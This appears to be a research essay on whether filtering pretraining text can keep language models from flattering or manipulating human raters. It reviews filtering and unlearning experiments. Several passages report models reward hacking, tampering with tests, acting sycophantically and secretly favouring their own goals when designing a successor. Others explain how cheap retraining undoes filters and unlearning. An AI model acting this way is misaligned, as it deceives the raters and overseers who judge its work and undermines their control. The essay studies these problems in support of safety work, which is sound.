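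The filter looks weak against rater exploitation. It leaves in the third of the web where people flatter, sell and argue, so a model would probably start out about as likely to give flattering or overconfident answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on moral reframing and deep canvassing also suggest that the techniques the filter removes may not be the most effective.

A wide filter would try to remove all social content, which makes up about 74% of the sample. This includes the 63% that counts as demonstration in the broad sense, plus news articles, question-and-answer forums and personal profiles. Nearly a third of the remaining text would be content listings, such as site maps, product catalogues and search results. The rest would include reference articles, tutorials, academic papers, data tables and software documentation, minus whatever the narrow filter had already removed. A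 model trained on this text would come closer to the system without human models that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, but it would lose much of what models learn from social text.

A broad filter for social text could in principle remove examples of flattery and agreement, which the narrow filter can't, but only if it were almost perfect. If it caught 90% of social text, the remaining corpus would still be 23% social, because the filter would have removed most of the corpus. To get social text down to 0.1% of the remainder, it would have to catch about 99.97%, which is far beyond what Hojel and colleagues achieved for mathematics on sites devoted to mathematics. The developer would then have to teach the model to hold a conversation, and the usual way is to train it on examples of people asking for help and getting agreeable answers.

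## How well has filtering worked for hazardous biology and medicine?

Nobody appears to have published a working filter for persuasion, narrow or wide. The best evidence on what filtering can achieve comes from biology and medicine, where researchers have removed a subject from the training text, trained models on the rest and tested their knowledge.

### A word list, then a classifier

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to stop a model learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. To be able to publish their work, they used a fairly harmless stand-in, the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a test with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The makers of WMDP-Bio also supplied 24,453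 scientific papers that contain this knowledge and 66,360 on biology in general.

The filter's first stage checks each document against a list of technical terms. A language model extracted terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers. The researchers kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "newcastle disease virus". A document passes if it contains fewer than two of them. This stage cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents using almost no compute.

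A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest. It removes a document if any part scores above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even weak signs of hazardous content are enough. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' test set, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share must be lower on web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but with the classifier at a stricter setting of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94%. If that setting identifies hazardous documents about correctly, roughly nine in ten of the documents the list flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier at its usual setting, the filter removed a report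 on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about disguising code.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate stage with more scientific papers and worked questions, so the researchers could filter that stage differently from the first.

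They also had to repair the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. One repaired version leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. In the other, the model never sees the options together, and they check which answer it gives the highest probability.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General tests, average |
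|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced scores to about chance on the version of the test where models couldn't compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. They may have retained some of the knowledge or just been good at eliminating wrong options.

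The general scores barely changed, although the filter had removed tens of millions of harmless documents. This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that a model can lose a lot of harmless text without obvious damage. But the filtered models trained on other documents in place of the removed ones, and the general tests cover exam subjects, physical common sense and completing short passages. They don't measure whether a model has become worse at calming an angry customer.

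### Retraining and open books

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models improved, but still scored below the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge at all.

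The filter failed a different test, which used 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but they did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

A conversation can supply the missing facts in much the same way. If a user mentions that they spent three months on a poem and are nervous about showing it to anyone, the model has most of what it needs to flatter them. Even a question alone often shows what the user would like to hear.

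The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false facts, then mixing the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology writing helped the models guess. The result is better evidence about the test than about what the models knew, but it is a reason not to assume that altered text about a subject is harmless.

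### A third of the lead over guessing

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with about half on the multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and questions. At the setting Anthropic chose, the filter caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

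The team had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones and tested six ways of telling them apart. The best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content. It had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter.

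That filter slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons. The small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues think that real web documents may differ too much from the ones Claude wrote, and that harm may be too subtle to define in writing. Both problems would probably be worse for persuasion. A classifier could do very well on invented examples of manipulation and still be useless as a filter, and the developer would find out only after pretraining a model.

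### Filtering word by word

In their experiments with medicine, Rathi and Radford removed single tokens instead of whole documents. To identify medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of signals, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They found 600 medical signals in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these signals were unusually strong. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that set off at least one, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. This method was too slow for the whole corpus, so they used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on that sample to label the rest.

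They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. To express the damage in terms of computation, they calculated

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker made the largest model as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model that had received less than one seven-thousandth of the training. Removing whole documents was less effective, making it only as bad as an unfiltered model that had received about one-thirtieth of the training. Both methods worked better on larger models, because larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered data.

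Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities. When the models answered health questions in their own words, those trained with token filtering scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

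The slowdown describes how badly a model predicts medical text. We can't use it as the cut in starting odds in the formula for feedback training, because nobody has measured its relation to how often a model gives a particular kind of answer.

The best classifier still disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less once there were many. A developer can compensate for these errors by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, which can learn the permitted subjects from less text. But the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

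Labels for persuasion would probably be much noisier, since Hojel and colleagues' labellers often disagreed even about a document's subject or format. More encouragingly, a token classifier trained on a weaker model's poor labels became more accurate than that model, though a document classifier trained on such labels did not.

Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model good at medicine. These are largely the same text for medicine, but not for persuasion, because a model can learn to persuade from examples in text about other subjects.

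*DETER* combines filtering with active suppression. While pretraining a model on filtered text, the researchers repeatedly adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression requires text that represents the unwanted knowledge, and for persuasion much of that text would be ordinary conversation.

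### Viruses and protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from sequences of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers already filter their training data. Evo 2 learns from genomes, but its training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's training data excludes a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

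In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins to find out how long such a filter lasts. As in the medical experiments, the filter had a greater effect on larger models, here reducing their skill with viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

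A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a wide one. For the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries, and the narrowest, which covered only viruses that infect humans, removed 0.11%. The widest filter removed about 42 times as many entries, but the resulting increase in errors on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. This was partly because the narrow filter covered most of the retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted most accurately. Filtering out some families also had little effect on the models' errors on the others, which suggests that models have to learn each family largely from its own examples.

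Further training on the filtered-out proteins brought the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level. This took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost only 47 to 79 US dollars. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the work of finding the missing data, but viral sequences are mostly public.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and state that less than $100 would reverse the filtering. The first figure looks sound, but the evidence doesn't support the second, because the filtered models were still behind after the retraining. A longer run might have closed the gap, and would also have been cheap.

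Another of their tests is closer to feedback training. They trained the largest models further to predict mutations, using laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, but the filtered model recovered part of a lost ability without training on any of the removed data.

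Training on Wikipedia text in *Deep Ignorance* did not restore what the filter had removed, perhaps because the text offered neither the missing facts nor practice at using them. Feedback training gives a model a lot of practice at winning approval. If persuasion is like predicting mutations in this respect, that practice could restore some of what a filter had removed, even if none of the questions or answers mentioned psychology. But proteins are very different from conversation, so this is only a reason to run the same test on a language model.

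### What developers say they filter

Commercial developers reveal little about their filters. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't specify there what the classifiers look for.

Anthropic's filters evidently leave a good deal of biology in its models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore still relies on controlling who can use the knowledge, as well as on keeping it out of the model.

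Rathi and Radford list OpenAI, Google and Meta among the developers that use basic filtering for safety. But in its 2025 summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI noted that none of the companies reporting such filters had described their methods, how much data they removed or what effect the filtering had. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific. The developers of Beam, a language model, removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and they plan to add filters for individual harms.

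Neither Anthropic's sentence nor Beam's list mentions persuasion or manipulation. Chen and colleagues come closest at the end of their report on weapons, where they propose filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or exploit flaws in its reward, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. This would remove some knowledge of how to exploit raters, but it is aimed at text about AI and would leave in nearly everything people have written about influencing one another.

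### Would persuasion be as easy to filter?

Biology and medicine have a distinctive vocabulary, so a text containing the word "phlebovirus" is almost certainly about viruses. Persuasion often relies on ordinary phrases like "trust me", which can appear in almost any kind of text. A word list for persuasion would therefore find some of the research and miss most of the practice. *Position* similarly notes that keyword filters can remove specific facts fairly easily, whereas abstract concepts call for a trained model.

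Filtering without a word list would take a manageable amount of compute, but it would be hard to do accurately. If the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had read every document, filtering would have used about 3.5% of training compute instead of 0.83%, assuming that the flagged documents were of average length. But the word list had already caught nearly all the hazardous documents, and the classifier only had to identify the harmless ones caught with them. A persuasion classifier would have to find its targets by itself, and Anthropic's experiment shows how badly a promising classifier can fail at that.

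Hazardous biology also appears in relatively few documents. The stricter setting in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 1% of the pretraining text, and the widest protein filter removed less than 5%. Research on persuasion and practical advice about it are just as rare, but text that demonstrates persuasion may make up a third of the web or more. A protein model learns little about one viral family from another, but a language model probably learns many of the same things from a sales letter, a sermon and a teenager's plea for a later bedtime. If one kind of text were removed, the model could still learn them from the others.

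The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Telling raters what they want to hear is a behaviour rather than a domain of knowledge like behavioural economics. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. This matters more for persuasion than for virology because many more examples of persuasion would slip through the filter.

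The scarcity of biological data also protects a filtered model after training. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that attackers would find it harder to get good retraining data than to pay for computing time, and notes that the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their papers and questions. Scarcity would not stop a model from learning to exploit raters, because feedback training supplies the relevant data.

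The researchers' other great advantage was having tests with right answers. A script can mark thousands of exam questions in minutes, so Rathi and Radford could train a series of models and see how each filter setting affected them. A developer could write a similar exam on anchoring and loss aversion, but a model that failed it might still flatter people as much as an unfiltered model does.

A better measure would be how often people accept wrong answers, but Wen and colleagues needed 45 paid evaluators to measure that for a handful of models. Repeating this for every version of a filter would take far longer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A developer could use a language model in place of the evaluators while comparing filters, and hire people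 only for the final check. That would make the experiment practical, provided the model accepts the same wrong answers as people do.

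## Does filtering change how a model behaves as well as what it knows?

The filters for biology and medicine kept facts out of models, but filters aimed at bad behaviour have worked less consistently. *Deep Ignorance* cites two other groups that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

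The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. For example, a model can describe an obscure virus only if it has read about that virus. They suggest that filtering doesn't work for propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them. It can insult someone with words it learned from any part of its training data.

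They call this speculation, and the experiments behind it used different models, filters and tests. If they are right, though, a filter could leave a model unable to define loss aversion but still as inclined to flatter people as before.

### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. For some models, they used a classifier to score documents from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and obscenity, and removed every document above a threshold. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic writing, even after all the models had been trained further on labelled examples. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on text from which the least toxic documents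 had been removed.

They also tried leaving out whole sources. Removing books, the most toxic source in their data, reduced toxic output by about 6% and recognition of toxic text by about 1%. This is relevant to persuasion because a wide filter would also have to drop most novels. The 1% loss is small, but it comes from a test of spotting insults, which are usually easier to spot than manipulation.

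Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied how toxic training data affects later attempts to make a model less toxic. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

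| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Instruction training | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Steering it weakly worked better than steering the clean model strongly, and did much less damage to the ability to predict ordinary text. Under strong steering, 38.5% of automated attacks designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded against it, compared with 46% against the clean model. When 4chan's share of the training data rose above 10%, however, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

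Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

A developer can adjust a concept with an entanglement near 0 without disturbing the others, but adjusting one with an entanglement near 1 also changes some other concept. In a toy network with twelve concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data began highly entangled and became less so as its share of the data grew. On this account, filtering leaves toxicity in the model but entangled with other concepts, which makes it hard to suppress.

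Something similar could happen with flattery. But the later training in these experiments always pushed against toxicity, while feedback training can push towards flattery because the raters are the people who fall for it. A clear internal direction for flattery would help a developer reduce it, but might also make it easier for training with a reward model to increase it. The steering results therefore seem a better guide to rater exploitation than the preference-training result, since with steering the developer chooses which way to push.

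### Rewriting instead of removing

The other group was Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had safety training, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers trained them a little further on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to wear safety training away. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

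- The model trained on all the text complied 38.8% of the time.
- The model trained only on text with a score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time.
- Adding harmful text rewritten in an educational style brought the rate down to 33.6%. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child.
- Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests brought it down to 25.1%.
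- Adding essays on why the requests were harmful brought it down to 20.0%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but a rise of five points is modest, and the filtered text was also less varied. *Deep Ignorance* later ran other attacks on models from this project. The filtered models did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones, which suggests that filtering alone made little difference either way.

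Rewriting brings larger and more useful gains here. A developer could likewise rewrite a seduction manual as an article about how each technique works and whom it hurts. The model would keep the knowledge that Skladany wants to ban, but would learn it along with the reasons not to use it.

### Could a filtered model recognise manipulation?

Rathi and Radford found that their medical filter made models easier to control, though they had expected it to make them harder to control, as the toxicity filters had. They took their largest chat-trained models and trained them to refuse health questions while still answering everyday requests. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused hardly any everyday requests. Other filters did less well. A model that had read the medical tokens without learning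 to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think the successful model had an easy task, because it only had to separate words it had learned from words it hadn't. To check, they tested whether the filtered models' internal activity could be used to distinguish different kinds of text. It separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but was much less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease.

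No such shortcut exists for toxicity, as Rathi and Radford point out, because the words that make up an insult still appear in a filtered model's training data. Persuasion is surely more like toxicity. Every word of "you're the only one who really understands this" is common, so nothing in it would be unfamiliar to a filtered model.

A developer wouldn't want a model to refuse everything to do with influence, either. The model should encourage a nervous student without flattering them, but the filter removes text about both encouragement and flattery. Telling these apart is like telling neurology from infectious disease, a distinction the filtered models had trouble making.

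A narrow filter would remove text that explains how flattery works and why it can do harm, but leave examples of flattery in the data. The model could then still flatter users but understand less well what an instruction such as "don't manipulate the user" rules out. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which may be small because the model could still learn about manipulation from novels, where characters often accuse each other of it.

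### Good examples and missing ones

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best evidence that filtering can change how a model tends to behave. Their filter removed documents about AI, which made up roughly 9% of the pretraining text. They also trained two models on unfiltered text with added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's added documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well. In one test scenario, an AI designing its successor had to choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own goals.

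The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match one set of questions. They held back a second set, taken from a textbook, to test whether the effect would carry over to other questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before instruction training.

| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
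| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone cut misaligned choices by about a third on the matched questions and by nearly half on the others. That counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that filtering doesn't work for propensities. But adding good examples reduced them far more, and combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone. After instruction and preference training, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model (9% versus 34%) when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

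The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. Tice and colleagues think this is why the examples worked better than filtering, which left a model with almost no examples of how an AI should act when the stakes are high. To discourage a model from exploiting raters, the equivalent might be stories in which an assistant could win approval by inventing a quotation but instead admits that it can't find the passage.

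These results come from small models choosing between two written options, so they may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when a rater is judging it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) also cites some contrary evidence, a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of this kind of training often disappeared after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

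### Documents about cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and rater exploitation is the case where the flaw is in a person's judgement. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it hack rewards (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They wrote two sets of synthetic documents, one describing a Claude that often hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it.

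The largest model tested hacked its reward in 4.7% of responses before training on either set of documents, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second. A smaller model was trained on the documents and then taught only how to format its answers. The first set also made this model more likely to agree with a user's politics, and the second made it less likely. More realistic training afterwards removed the worst behaviour, such as tampering with a program's tests, but left weaker effects on other behaviour.

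The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so filtering with a word list would have removed both, including the set that improved the model's behaviour. Both sets also taught the model what reward hacking is, but they affected its behaviour differently because they made different claims about Claude. If the same holds for persuasion, a psychology textbook would affect a model's behaviour less than an article complaining that chatbots flatter everyone. Whether it does is very uncertain, since Hu and colleagues used around 100 million tokens of text on this one subject, far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining.

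In a further test, Hu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instruction training, after which they reasoned very little about how to maximise reward. The models were then trained in a simple setting that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those earlier trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had apparently left a tendency that normal tests didn't detect.

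### What happens when an ignorant model finds the trick

In the online discussion of the work by Tice and colleagues, a safety researcher raised an objection that applies directly to filtering persuasion. Removing text about reward hacking would probably make a model less likely to try it, but training would probably reward such hacking eventually. A model with no context for what it had found might then generalise worse, becoming more broadly misaligned and less likely to correct itself.

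Filtering lowers the odds that a model exploits its raters at the start of feedback training, but it could make each exploiting answer that still occurs more harmful. A model that has read about flattery might learn only that this particular reward favours flattery, while one that hasn't might learn something broader, such as that pleasing people matters more than being right.

The team replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. They worried that a filtered model would also understand the risks of AI poorly, which would make it less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers. They preferred to add good examples, such as stories about AIs that go through flawed training and learn to hack the reward but otherwise stay good.

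Some evidence suggests that context affects how a model behaves. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can start to behave badly elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, feedback training only partly fixed this in Anthropic's experiments, because the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, a similar prompt let a model learn to cheat without the bad behaviour spreading.

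Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could get the same protection from training on documents, which is close to what the team had suggested. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. After this, its answers favoured reward hacking, even under pressure. They then trained it on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by cheating. It was quicker to learn to cheat than models that had never seen the documents, and it ended up more misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

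The faster cheating supports the proposal, since a model that knows about a trick finds it sooner, although the documents also praised the trick. The other results are harder to interpret. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour and the new text could not override that. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat took on those views.

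A filtered model might never have formed the old association. If so, cheating might spread to other behaviour less than it does in an ordinary model, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. New documents might also work better on such a model because they would have no old association to override. I don't think anyone can tell from this evidence which effect would be stronger, but an experiment with a filtered model could settle it fairly directly.

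### From harmless persuasion to harmful persuasion

Even if a filter kept manipulation out of pretraining, a developer might accidentally bring the tendency back. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, leaving out arguments written to deceive. They then put the model in conversations with simulated users who doubted some claim, and counted how often it tried to persuade them without being asked.

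After the training, the model tried to persuade the user on conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. On plainly harmful claims, such as that the user should kidnap someone, the rate rose from 0 to 4%. It also rose on harmless matters of opinion, from 59% to 72%, but hardly changed on controversial subjects. The researchers measured attempts, not success, and used one small model, so the exact figures don't mean much.

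The model presumably knew how to argue before this training, but the examples taught it to take a side without being asked. No filter for manipulation would have caught them, because each was an honest argument about something harmless. Steering the model with an internal direction for persuasion did not reliably have the same effect, so the tendency may not depend on a single concept that a developer could find and switch off.

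Removing the bad parts of a dataset can also leave a model's tendency to misbehave in place. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic records of AI agents at work, some of which included harmful actions. Models trained on these records became more misaligned, and cutting out the harmful actions made no difference. Generating harmless records from the start did help, so the tendency seems to have come from how the model that generated the records wrote, rather than from any passage a reader could identify. Instruction data written by flattering chatbots might have the same problem.

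Filtering later training data can work, though. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that predicts what misbehaviour a dataset will cause. Its developers used it to filter a real chat dataset. On multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, although an ordinary classifier did equally well in one. Unlike Skladany's filter, which removes text by subject, this one removes text by the behaviour it is likely to cause.

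### Knowledge, skill or propensity?

If rater exploitation depended mainly on knowledge, a narrow filter should reduce it sharply. Giving the model a page about how hurried readers judge answers should then restore it, much as abstracts restored the filtered models' performance in biology. Knowledge may be the main factor in a few tactics, such as recognising a dependent user from small hints. That explanation doesn't fit the programs that a model wrote after training against a script and that fooled evaluators.

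A model's skill at arguing explains more of its ability to exploit raters than its knowledge of persuasion and psychology does. It can learn to argue consistently for a wrong answer from almost any text in which people argue. Arguing for a right answer takes the same skill, so a filter strong enough to remove it would also make honest answers worse. A weaker filter would probably only delay exploitation.

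Propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, fits the evidence best. The models that Wen and colleagues trained misled people much less when rewarded for correct answers. The documents about reward hacking also shifted behaviour in either direction, although they taught much the same facts.

Some of this propensity exists before any rater is involved. Yang and colleagues found that three base models already sided with the user's stated opinion 71 to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choice. They also measured how strongly each training dataset activated the models' internal direction for sycophancy. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction training, though they caution that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour. By contrast, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of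 17 models in which alignment training made sycophancy worse. Both findings could be true if earlier text creates the tendency and raters strengthen it.

On this reading, removing psychology textbooks would do little to reduce flattery. Removing flattering answers from the instruction data could lower the rate of flattery before feedback training begins, and adding examples of assistants that admit what they don't know might lower it further. Feedback training could still raise the rate again if raters kept rewarding flattery.

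A direct test of the proposal could also compare these explanations if the developer added good examples for half of the models trained with psychology text and half of those trained without it. Adding the examples would take relatively little compute. When Tice and colleagues added theirs only in the last 1% of base training, the finished model chose the misaligned option 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they spread them throughout.

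## Could the knowledge be unlearned after pretraining?

Unlearning changes a finished model, so a developer can try it without pretraining again. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that an unlearned model should ideally behave like one trained without the unwanted text from the start. Hardly anyone can afford to train that comparison model, so researchers instead check that the unlearned model no longer produces the unwanted content and can still do everything else. A model can pass both checks and still contain the knowledge.

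### Scrambling a model's internal activity

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), a method from the makers of the WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge, interferes with these numbers, the model's internal activity, in three steps:

1. Choose a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed.
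2. Show the model text from the forget domain and adjust its weights so that the layer's activity moves towards a scaled copy of u.
3. Show it text from the retain domain and penalise any change from the original model's activity.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate or run together, and training minimises

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the layer's activity in the model being changed, h₀ is its activity in the original model, c sets the size of the target, and α sets the weight given to the retain domain. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

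Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to interrupt harmful answers, also holds activity steady on text the model should still handle. On the forget domain it has no fixed target and only pushes the activity away from its original direction, by penalising

max(0, cos(h(forget), h₀(forget)))

The cosine is 1 when the new activity points the same way as the old and 0 when the two are at right angles, so the push stops once the cosine reaches 0.

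Both methods need examples of what to keep. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU to medicine, they used medical papers as the forget domain and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, as the retain domain. That division wouldn't work for persuasion, because many of those books are novels full of people influencing each other.

### Hidden or erased?

Neither formula requires the model to lose a fact. The easiest way to satisfy them may be to recognise the subject and disturb the model's activity at that point, leaving the knowledge in the weights. Further training would then only have to undo the disturbance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that existing methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's activity, and that later training reverses these changes most easily. Changing the weaker patterns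 instead made the removal last longer.

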